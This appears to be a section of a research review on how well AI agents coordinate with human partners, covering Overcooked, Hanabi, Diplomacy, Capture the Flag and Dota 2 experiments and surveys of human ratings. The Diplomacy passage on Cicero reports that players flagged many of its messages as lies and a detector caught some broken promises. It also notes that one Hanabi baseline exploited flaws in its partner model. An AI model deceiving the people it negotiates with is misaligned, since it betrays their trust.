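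A good score with many partners does not prove that an agent adapts. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that a best response to a large pool can settle into one compromise that works passably with everyone. They show this with artificial partners in a signalling game of 16 rounds. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks a letter from A to D. Bob then guesses the number, winning or losing 1 point, or opts out for 0. The number is revealed after each round, so Bob could learn Alice's code. But a single Bob trained with all the Alices increasingly stopped adapting as the training pool grew. An agent that kept several specialist Bobs, and chose between them by inferring what Alice was doing, did better.

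The closest thing to a test of adaptation with people comes from Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*. Their agent has two levels. The upper level watches the game and picks one of five or six "skills", and the lower level carries it out. During training, the lower level earns a bonus for making each skill distinct:

bonus = D_KL( π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s) )

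Here s is the situation and z is the chosen skill. The bonus is the KL divergence between the agent's behavior under that skill and its average behavior over all its skills. HiPT, the earlier two-level method used for comparison, has no such bonus for its lower level, and its skills can collapse into one.

Both agents trained with the same 16 partners, so the partners can't explain a difference between them. Twenty-four people played with both agents in the five original kitchens. Scores were higher with the new agent than with HiPT in every kitchen: 118 versus 80 in Cramped Room, 198 versus 136 in Asymmetric Advantages, 60 versus 46 in Coordination Ring, 63 versus 40 in Counter Circuit and 35 versus 20 in Forced Coordination. These are gains of 30% to 75%, although Ahmad and colleagues report 22% to 47% in their text. In sample games, the agent's choice of skill followed what the person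 was doing, such as which way they went round the ring. But the bonus may simply have made the agent a better player, because the researchers didn't test a version that had to keep one skill for the whole game.

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation in their agent's internal state. A simple classifier could use that state to tell whether an artificial partner was a copy from early, midway or late in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same method failed with the agent that had trained only on varied kitchens.

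The agent also played differently with skilled and unskilled partners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the nearer pot held one onion and the other pot held two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot and left the partner to add the last one. With an unskilled partner, it tended to head for the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The classifier's estimates of human players' skill loosely matched how much experience they said they had.

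This is good evidence that the agent adapts to artificial partners, and weaker evidence that it adapts to people. It doesn't show how many of the extra points came from adapting. To measure that, researchers could have people play with the same agent twice, once normally and once with its memory of the partner erased every few seconds. If the scores were equal, the agent's success would have come from what it learned before the game began.

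## Experiments with expert human players

The Overcooked studies mostly recruited people without regard to skill. Experts might be easier partners for an agent because they make fewer mistakes and play more consistently, but they might also be harder to work with because they expect a partner to understand signals that are not in the rules. The most direct evidence about expert partners comes from Hanabi. Experienced players have also played with agents in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, and in two team video games, Capture the Flag and Dota 2.

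### Models of strong players

An agent that learns a best response to a clone of human play depends on the quality of the clone, and strong players are hard to clone. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a chess program that imitates people's moves without looking ahead. The differences in strength between versions of Maia were much smaller than those between the players they learned from. The strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but seemed to play below their level except in the fastest games.

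A likely reason is that strong players plan further ahead. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the program search through possible continuations, but weighted the search towards moves that people tend to make. The share of human moves it predicted rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900. These gains are small, but with some of the settings that improved its predictions, the program also won more than 90% of games against the plain imitator.

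This approach is now known as piKL. In the version that Hu and colleagues (2022) use for Hanabi, the probability that a player takes action a is

P(a) ∝ π_anchor(a | τ) · exp[ Q(τ, a) / λ ]

where τ is everything the player has seen and done so far. The first factor is the action's human likelihood, which comes from a clone called the anchor. Q is the score the team can expect after the action, which the agent estimates by simulating the rest of the game. λ sets the balance between the two. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are in proportion to the right-hand side and add up to 1.

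Suppose people take action A 60% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B is worth two more points on average. With λ at 10, the player chooses A about five times as often as B. With λ at 1, it chooses B slightly more often than A, and with λ at 0.5, it chooses B about nine times as often. The player will rarely choose an action that people almost never take unless the action has a very large advantage, which makes it hard for the agent to develop its own conventions. The Hanabi proxies described earlier rely on a similar penalty.

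### The three steps of piKL3

Hu and colleagues built their agent, piKL3, using about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, a website where people of all levels play. The average score in these games was 15.88. A model trained to imitate these players averaged 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself, partly because it always took the action it considered most likely and so avoided many of the players' occasional mistakes.

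1. **Model players of different strengths.** The researchers generated 250,000 new games in which both players followed the piKL formula, with the clone as the anchor. They drew λ from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, so some players stayed close to ordinary human play and others were considerably stronger. They then trained a new model to imitate these games. Playing with itself, it averaged 21.8 points at its most human-like setting and 22.7 at its strongest.
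2. **Train a best response to that model.** To discourage the agent from exploiting flaws in the model, the researchers had it maximize Q(τ, a) + λ · log π_clone(a | τ), with λ at 0.1. If people make one move 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, the rarer move has to be worth about 0.4 points more before the agent prefers it.
3. **Search again during play.** People sometimes create positions that the agent never met in training, where its choice can be very bad. Before each move, piKL3 therefore simulates 5,000 continuations and applies the piKL formula again, now with the agent from step 2 as the anchor and λ at 2. This keeps it close to what it learned unless the simulations reveal a serious mistake.

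For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a baseline agent as a best response to the original clone, with none of these additions. The baseline averaged 23.19 with the clone, while the clone averaged only 19.72 with itself. They suspect that the baseline scored so high because it had learned to exploit the clone's flaws.

### Fifty-six testers and three partners

In the first experiment, 56 testers each played one game with the baseline, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert, in random order. The researchers recruited the testers through Reddit, social media advertisements, the BoardGameArena forum and Hanabi chat groups. The expert partners had all played for more than 500 hours. The players could not chat. Random usernames and deliberate pauses helped hide which partners were AI agents. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

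The table shows average scores, with one standard error. Testers rated their own skill, so an "expert" tester did not have to meet the 500-hour standard.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
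| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Both agents did better than human experts with the testers overall, but human experts did better with testers who were also experts. Hu and colleagues attribute this to serious players sharing a few well-known sets of conventions, which let two strangers quickly recognise what the other is doing. The agents learned from BoardGameArena, which few of these players use.

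The same conventions probably hurt experts when they played with beginners. An expert who tries a finesse with a beginner may lose the team a life, while an agent that learned from ordinary players is less likely to try one. Experts also had little practice at this kind of game. Hu and colleagues say the two-player version isn't especially popular among advanced players, who mostly play with people they know.

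In games with expert testers, the agents probably fell short of human experts more because of a few disastrous games than because of slightly worse play throughout. The error margins are consistent with the team losing all its lives, and so scoring zero, in two of the 14 games with piKL3 and three of the 14 with the baseline, and averaging about 22 points in the rest. None of the 14 games with human experts can have ended in zero, because even one would have made the margin much wider.

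The groups were small, so these results are only suggestive. Overall, piKL3's lead over human experts is about 1.4 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Among expert testers, human partners led piKL3 by about 1.7 standard errors and the baseline by about 2.5, so the evidence that a fellow expert was the better partner is stronger in the comparison with the baseline.

Whether experts are easier partners depends on whether an agent's score is judged on its own or against what another expert would achieve. piKL3 scored highest with experts, though only slightly higher than with intermediate players, while the baseline scored lower with experts than with intermediate players. Another expert sets a much higher standard, and neither agent reached it.

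### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected the extra steps in piKL3 to matter most with strong partners. To test this, they had experts play up to 20 games each, switching between the two agents after every game. This time the players knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

| | Baseline | piKL3 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 | |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 0.097 |
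| Perfect scores of 25 | 22.5% | 31.9% | 0.058 |

Neither difference is significant at the 5% level. The p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12. The error margins also assume that every game is independent, although the same experts played many of them. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so even if the improvement is real, it is unclear which step produced it.

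Both agents' high scores may be the more striking result. Experts averaged about three points more with piKL3 than the expert testers had in their single games, and about four more with the baseline. These experts may have learned the agents' habits, or played more carefully because they were paid by the point and knew their partner was an AI. They were also a different group of players from the testers. Averages over all the games can't separate these explanations.

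Practice doesn't always lead to shared conventions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played 50 rounds with either another person or GPT-5, without being told which. The players took turns describing an abstract figure for the other to pick out. People formed conventions with people, and GPT-5 did so with copies of itself, but people and GPT-5 did not form them with each other. The participants were not experts. An expert who expects a partner to use an established system might find forming conventions easier, or might be less willing to develop a new one.

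In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 members of a chess club, with ratings from 400 to 2200, each shared a side with the AI agent Maia in "hand-and-brain" chess, where one partner names the kind of piece to move and the other chooses the move. Maia always played at a 1500 level, so it was much stronger than some partners and much weaker than others. Keeping the agent the same makes it easier to see how a partner's skill changes the collaboration, including who should lead.

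### Self-play among human-like Diplomacy players

Hanabi players all share one goal, but in many tasks partners have interests of their own. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. On every turn they write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position, or support another unit, including another player's. Only one player can win outright, by taking 18 centres, but doing so is almost impossible without help from other players.

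In "no-press" Diplomacy, players cannot send messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins, a player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. A player with ten centres scores 51% if the other six have four each. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78%, corrected for luck, over 26 games against top human players. The players had been able to practise against it as much as they liked.

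In the seven-player version, by contrast, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, averaged 11.0%, below an equal share. One SearchBot among six copies of DORA averaged only 1.1%, so DORA's low score reflected incompatible ways of playing and not just weak play. Separate training runs of DORA were also incompatible. One run averaged 7.5% among six copies of a second run, and the second averaged 3.2% among six copies of the first.

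The availability of allies explains much of the difference. Suppose two players want to attack a third. Either can attack while the other supports, but a support order works only if it exactly matches the move. If both attack, or both try to support, the plan fails. Who attacks and who supports is a matter of convention, and self-play gives an agent no reason to learn the convention that people use. The guarantee that self-play offers in two-player zero-sum games does not extend to a game with seven players who need allies.

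### Diplodocus and the human tournament

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. During training, each simulated player i maximizes

expected score − λ · D_KL( πᵢ ‖ τᵢ )

where πᵢ is the player's policy and τᵢ is a clone of human play. As in piKL, a larger λ keeps the player closer to the clone. The researchers drew λ at random, so training included both cautious imitators and more calculating players. The finished agent, Diplodocus, assumes that others vary in this way but uses a small λ itself. As training went on, the version called Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves well. Agents without the penalty drifted away from human play.

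In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts, each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was, and they were paid by the hour to discourage collusion. The table shows some of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Ranks follow Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents and for the power each player controlled.

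| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot, a best response to a clone | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Human-regularised training clearly improved on self-play from scratch, with about twice DORA's average score. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that its lead over BRBot and the best people is well within the margins of error. DORA's result is also less bad than the theory might suggest, since it beat top players in the two-player game and still did about as well as an average participant once it needed allies. A contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, which is a flaw in the experiment.

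Three Diplomacy experts then reviewed anonymised games by the four agents. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like as an ally. They commented that DORA attacked too many neighbours and failed to support potential allies. BRBot offered support to everyone, often with senseless orders, so its offers carried little information.

The experts agreed less about Diplodocus itself. One called the overall strength of Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak", though each had reviewed a different set of games. Their complaints about how Diplodocus-High cooperated also differed. One thought it made little effort to cooperate, and another thought it sometimes picked fights with everyone. The third said it kept trying to work with a player who had refused or was attacking it, when it should have looked for another ally. A high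 average score can easily hide this kind of failure to adapt to a partner.

### Cicero: strategy and persuasion

The full game of Diplomacy adds private conversation between every pair of players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built Cicero to play this version (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). A planning program uses piKL to predict what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then chooses moves for Cicero and suggests moves for the player it is talking to. A language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, turns this plan into a message. For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with another player's help, the message might ask for support there. Other programs remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

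Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. Because the scores in each game add up to 100%, a high score for Cicero lowers its opponents' scores, so comparing the two averages slightly exaggerates its lead. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%.

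The website told users that it had taken part in AI research, but the opponents did not know that an agent was playing in their game. The result therefore shows that Cicero could find allies among people who took it for a person, but not how much the conversation contributed. Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not plan how they would affect its relationships with other players over the whole game.

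Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to evaluate Cicero's negotiation separately from its strategy. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, including some top players, for 24 games and told them that at least one opponent would be an AI. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero also finished with more supply centres than people did, on average, with each of the seven powers. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) but small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

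To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if a player then made a suggested move that had not been in their plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Cicero made about as many suggestions per message as people did.

People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from other people. They deliberately lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people. An automatic detector flagged Cicero for breaking promises less often than it flagged people, though only about half of its flags were correct.

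Some of the persuasion gap may therefore come from distrust of Cicero as well as from what it wrote. The players knew they were looking for an AI and got better at spotting it as a game went on, and they had good reason to resist a player who usually won. The result is still relevant because an agent at work will normally have to tell people that it is an AI.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The most useful kind of message added only about 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of the same agent probably have less need to explain themselves than an agent and a person do, so this experiment can't show that messages were useless with people. Together with the persuasion results, though, it makes strategy the more likely source of most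 of Cicero's success.

### Mixed teams in Capture the Flag and Dota 2

Carroll and colleagues suspected that the success of mixed human-AI teams in Capture the Flag and Dota came from the agents' individual ability. In both games, unlike in Hanabi, a strong player can do a lot alone, for example by winning fights.

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together, with changing teammates and opponents on randomly generated maps (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Similarly varied training later helped agents in Overcooked. The agents in Capture the Flag saw only what a player would see on screen, and teammates could not communicate outside the game.

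In a tournament with people experienced in this type of game, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. The agents also won more often than strong human players did, both as opponents and as teammates. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates.

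The evidence for coordination is weak. Two equally good pairs of agents should each win about half the time, so replacing one agent with a person removed nearly all of the team's chance of winning. The person may have been a weaker player, the two may have worked badly together, or both. Similarly, a mixed team can do better than two people just because one member is an excellent player. A useful comparison would pair the agent with another agent that is as weak as the person but familiar from training. If that pair did better than the mixed team, poor coordination would be a likely cause of the mixed team's losses.

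The agents hit their targets 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds instead of 559. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to roughly the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people. Aim alone can't explain their success, but they may have had other individual strengths, such as navigation. Two professional games testers, who could talk freely, practised against one pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games. This is good evidence that the agents were strong against expert opponents, but the testers did not play as their teammates, so it doesn't show how well the agents cooperate with experts.

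Dota 2 is a contest between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which was trained mainly by self-play. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none, and won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. But its five players were copies of the same policy and received nearly the same information, so it did not need to understand a human teammate to beat human teams. For the same reason, the Diplodocus paper treats Dota 2 as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, the kind in which self-play works well.

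OpenAI Five also had a cooperative mode, with people and bots on the same team. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 18,689 players tried it. After a showcase match, OpenAI quoted Sheever, a well-known figure in the Dota community, who enjoyed having a teammate that "gave his life for me". The bot may have sacrificed itself because that usually helps a team win, whoever the teammate is. Both sides in the showcase had two people and three bots, so a mixed team was certain to win.

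## What people report about their AI partners

A mixed team can win even if one member contributes little or the people would not choose the same partner again. In most Overcooked kitchens, for example, one player can make the soups alone. Outside a game, people can also refuse to work with an agent whose actions make no sense to them, which makes its skill useless. Some researchers therefore measure how much partners rely on each other, and many ask people what they thought of the agent.

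### Reliance between partners in Overcooked

Biswas and colleagues use a measure called constructive interdependence to track reliance between partners. If a person leaves an onion on a counter and the agent puts it in a pot, the agent has relied on the person. Players who each fetch, cook and deliver on their own do not rely on each other, even if they make many soups.

The low reliance described above appeared with both real people and learned models of human players, although earlier papers had called these agents cooperative because of their high scores.

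Low reliance isn't always a fault, because in a kitchen where each player works fastest alone, passing onions across a counter wastes time. Biswas and colleagues also argue that questionnaires give only limited insight into cooperation. A person may be happy with an agent that does its own work and keeps out of the way, even if the two barely cooperate.

### SmartBot against Other-Play

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents as teammates for people in Hanabi, a game in which each player needs the other's hints. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. The other learned through Other-Play, a training method meant to prevent arbitrary conventions. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because its training had prepared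 it for unfamiliar partners.

Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, and the researchers balanced the order. The study was single-blind, meaning the players did not know which agent they had. After every game, they rated twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent". At the end, they compared the two agents directly on eight questions.

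The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = .71), but people's opinions of them did. People preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and understood the game better. The question about mental workload was the only one that showed no clear difference between the agents.

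With so few players, the study could have missed a modest difference in score between the agents. Even so, some players clearly preferred the agent they scored worse with. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Over three games, they had scored 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. In general, players rated the team's performance somewhat higher after high-scoring games, but their ratings of the agent's own play were not significantly related to the score.

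Siu and colleagues compared the 19 people who rated their own Hanabi experience at 6 or 7 with the ten who rated it lower. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly, but the experienced group rated the Other-Play agent lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and how well player and agent understood each other. Most of these differences exceeded one standard deviation.

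Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner whose moves follow no familiar pattern. They point out that experience correlated with higher scores for SmartBot (0.25) but not significantly for Other-Play (0.19). The two correlations are too close to prove much. The players' comments are more useful. One complained about the agent's response to hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". An experienced player gives a hint with a definite meaning in mind, and probably notices sooner than a novice when the partner ignores it.

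MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reports that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust the most, and that self-rated experts gave up on the agent more often. Giving up also distorted the measure of mental workload, where a low score is normally a good sign. Some people reported a low workload with the Other-Play agent because they had stopped trying to work with it.

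### Agent traits and teamwork ratings

The 2021 experiment had only one agent of each kind, so it could not show whether people disliked learned agents in general or only the one it tested. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Three agents followed rules, including one that moved at random. The other five had learned to play, three of them through off-belief learning, which starts from the literal content of hints.

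Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each was practice. The researchers combined the answers to six questions, about topics such as trust and predictability, into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't object to agents just because they are learned. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings, whereas people in the earlier study had clearly preferred SmartBot. The researchers nevertheless describe the two results as consistent. Differences in the players' experience could explain the change. Most of the 2021 players considered themselves experienced, and the novices among them rated the two agents about equally. The 2025 participants came from a university's general pool of research volunteers and its mailing lists.

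Siu and colleagues mainly wanted to find traits that designers could measure without people and use to predict the ratings, so they had the agents play 125 games in every pairing. The table shows each trait's correlation with the teamwork rating, excluding the random agent.

| Trait | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely one player's move is tied to the other's next move | 0.33 |
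| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind (learned agents only) | 0.23 |
| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.17 |
| How often it plays a card it knows is playable | 0.17 |
| Score with agents of other kinds | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the team's score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had earlier described the idea that an agent's scores with other kinds of agents indicate human preference as "still a hypothesis", and this experiment did not support it.

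The comparison among the other traits is less reliable than a sample of 241 suggests. A trait measured in games between agents has one value per agent, so without the random agent there were at most seven values to compare. The three off-belief agents had the most varied actions of the seven, and people may have liked the variety or something else about those agents. Even the most predictive trait accounted for only about 11% of the variation in ratings.

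Score matters more to people's ratings when agents' scores differ widely. When Siu and colleagues included the random agent, a very poor partner, the correlation between score and rating rose to 0.35. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three agents, and 48 ranked the highest scorer first. It averaged 476, compared with 356 and 370 for the others. That agent is also designed to predict its partner's intentions, so people may have valued this as well as its score.

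Siu and colleagues (2025) gathered more direct evidence about what annoys people by adding a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". They didn't tell players what counted as questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the information available to the agent was enough to show that the card would fail. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, it was enough to show that the discarded card was playable. When the agents played with one another, all but the random agent made such moves about 1% of the time or less. Evidently a few obvious mistakes can stand out in a game that otherwise goes well.

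The paper estimates that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often would lower the teamwork rating by 9 points. None of the seven agents discarded such cards in more than 0.5% of its moves, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. The more practical suggestion is to train agents to avoid moves that look like blunders to a person, even when those moves would help later, or to explain them beforehand. An agent trained this way might score a few points lower but keep a partner who would otherwise stop cooperating.

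### Standard questionnaires for people and agents

Most researchers write their own questions, which makes ratings difficult to compare across studies. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) develops two standard questionnaires and tests them in three studies with 409 people. Both use a scale from 1 to 6 and have a version for human partners with the same wording.

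The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as whether it "made clear what it wanted to achieve". They come from a theory of joint activity in which a good partner makes its intentions visible, behaves predictably and accepts direction, among other things. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements: three about the team as a whole, three about the respondent's own contribution and three about the partner's.

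In one study, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and in another, 133 electric-car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. In the study most relevant to coordination, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and an agent called Rainbow, which had learned the game by playing with Piers. Like a self-play agent, Rainbow had trained with only one kind of partner, though not with copies of itself.

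| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Person | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| The student's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The gap between the two agents was much larger than the gap between Piers and a person, so how a partner played mattered more than whether it was human. Students learned whether each partner was a person or an agent only after the games, but before filling in the questionnaires, so opinions about AI may explain part of Piers's small disadvantage. They can't easily explain why Rainbow did so much worse than Piers, since both were agents.

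Students rated their own contribution about the same with every partner. In the games with Rainbow, those who thought the agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36). Attig and colleagues suspect that people have a stable, flattering view of how cooperative they are, but note that Hanabi gives players little choice about cooperating. Players' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring each partner's contribution from the record of the game.

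The team began with 15 statements about cooperativity and dropped one, which was about whether the partner had realised that the two had different approaches to the goal. Students were less confident about their answers to it than to any of the others, and the answers fitted poorly with the rest of the scale. The dropped statement was close to a question about whether the partner could infer what the other was thinking. People may find it much harder to judge whether an agent understood them than whether it was predictable or pleasant to play with.

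The scales are reliable in the sense that people answer related questions consistently, except for the questions about their own contribution. It is less clear what a high rating predicts. Cooperativity ratings correlated with ratings of the partner's competence at 0.74 on average, so the scale may partly measure whether people were impressed. People also filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, which tends to make answers more alike. Attig and colleagues recommend comparing the ratings with task performance and error rates, but have not yet done so.

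### Responses to equally capable agents and people

None of these experiments separates the effect of an agent's behaviour from the effect of knowing that it is an agent. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, addressed this by combining 468 results from 146 studies that compared agents with human partners of matched performance. The agents included robots, chatbots and virtual characters, and in some studies a hidden person controlled them. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction for sample size is

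g = (average response to agents − average response to people) / standard deviation

A g of −0.5 therefore means that the average response to agents was half a standard deviation lower.

| Response | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
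| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Saying that one trusts the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Relying on the partner in practice | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Performance on the task | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

People rated agents as less competent than human partners who performed equally well, but they relied on the agents about as much and did the task about as well with them. A low competence rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean people will work badly with an agent. Appearance seems to explain some of the difference in ratings. The gap in perceived competence was −0.61 when the agent and the person looked different, but shrank to −0.17 and was no longer significant when they looked the same.

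These are averages over very different situations, and results for most ratings varied widely between studies. Matching the partners' performance also leaves out much of what bothered the Hanabi players, since agents that make baffling mistakes would not normally qualify. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) did not match performance. It had people in three-player games rate both human and AI teammates on fluency, trust, satisfaction and balance of work, and the human teammate remained a high standard for the agents to meet.

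The meta-analysis included no studies of generative AI because none that the search found met its criteria. People who use language models every day may have quite different expectations from people who met a scripted robot in a laboratory in 2010.

### Expectations, attitudes and short acquaintance

Opinions about imagined agents are an especially weak guide. In the meta-analysis, people who only read about an interaction rated the agent's rapport, empathy and similar qualities 0.71 standard deviations lower than a person's. Among people who had interacted with a partner, the difference was close to zero (0.08 in the agent's favour).

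This is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026). Mathur, Liang and colleagues asked 200 adults in the United States about chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals, for example a robot that notices when a visitor seems lost. They told participants to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average person. Participants were far more willing to have such agents available to others than to seek them out for themselves. Some may have had no need for the service, as the researchers point out, and others might change their minds after trying it.

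*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a game in which group members decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Among people who believed their group included an AI, those who trusted it more contributed more, but those who were more accepting of AI in general contributed less. Perhaps people who are comfortable with AI are also content to leave more of the contributing to it. But the two attitudes probably overlap, which can make such estimates unstable, so the second finding needs repeating. Most of these participants thought the AI had helped the group, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate.

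Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who spent little time with their AI partners. Students in Attig and colleagues' study rated each partner after two games. The participants who preferred Fictitious Co-Play agents in Overcooked had played for one minute with each partner they compared. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues note that most studies in their analysis covered a single meeting.

The ratings could be too high or too low because people had spent little time with their partners. People may find a new kind of partner interesting at first and then tire of it, or find it confusing until they learn its habits. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, which suggests that people were still learning. They might have warmed to the Other-Play agent after fifty games. But those who were ready to give up after three would probably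 never have played that many, so first impressions matter even if more play would have changed them.

A study that let people choose their partner repeatedly over several weeks would show whether their preferences last. If people kept choosing an agent over a human partner or working alone, that would be stronger evidence that they prefer it than a high rating after one session. The study would also show whether experienced players tolerate an agent's odd moves once they know what the moves mean.

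## Field studies and trials of language-model agents with professionals

Office work gives partners more ways to coordinate than a game does. An Overcooked player can only move and handle objects, and a Hanabi player can only give hints of a fixed kind. Someone who drafts a report with a language-model agent can explain what they want, object to a paragraph or ask what the agent is doing. The agent has also learned from human writing, so it starts with many human conventions. But office work is harder in other ways, because it rarely has a single agreed score, people often discover what they want only as the draft develops, and several people and agents may share one job.

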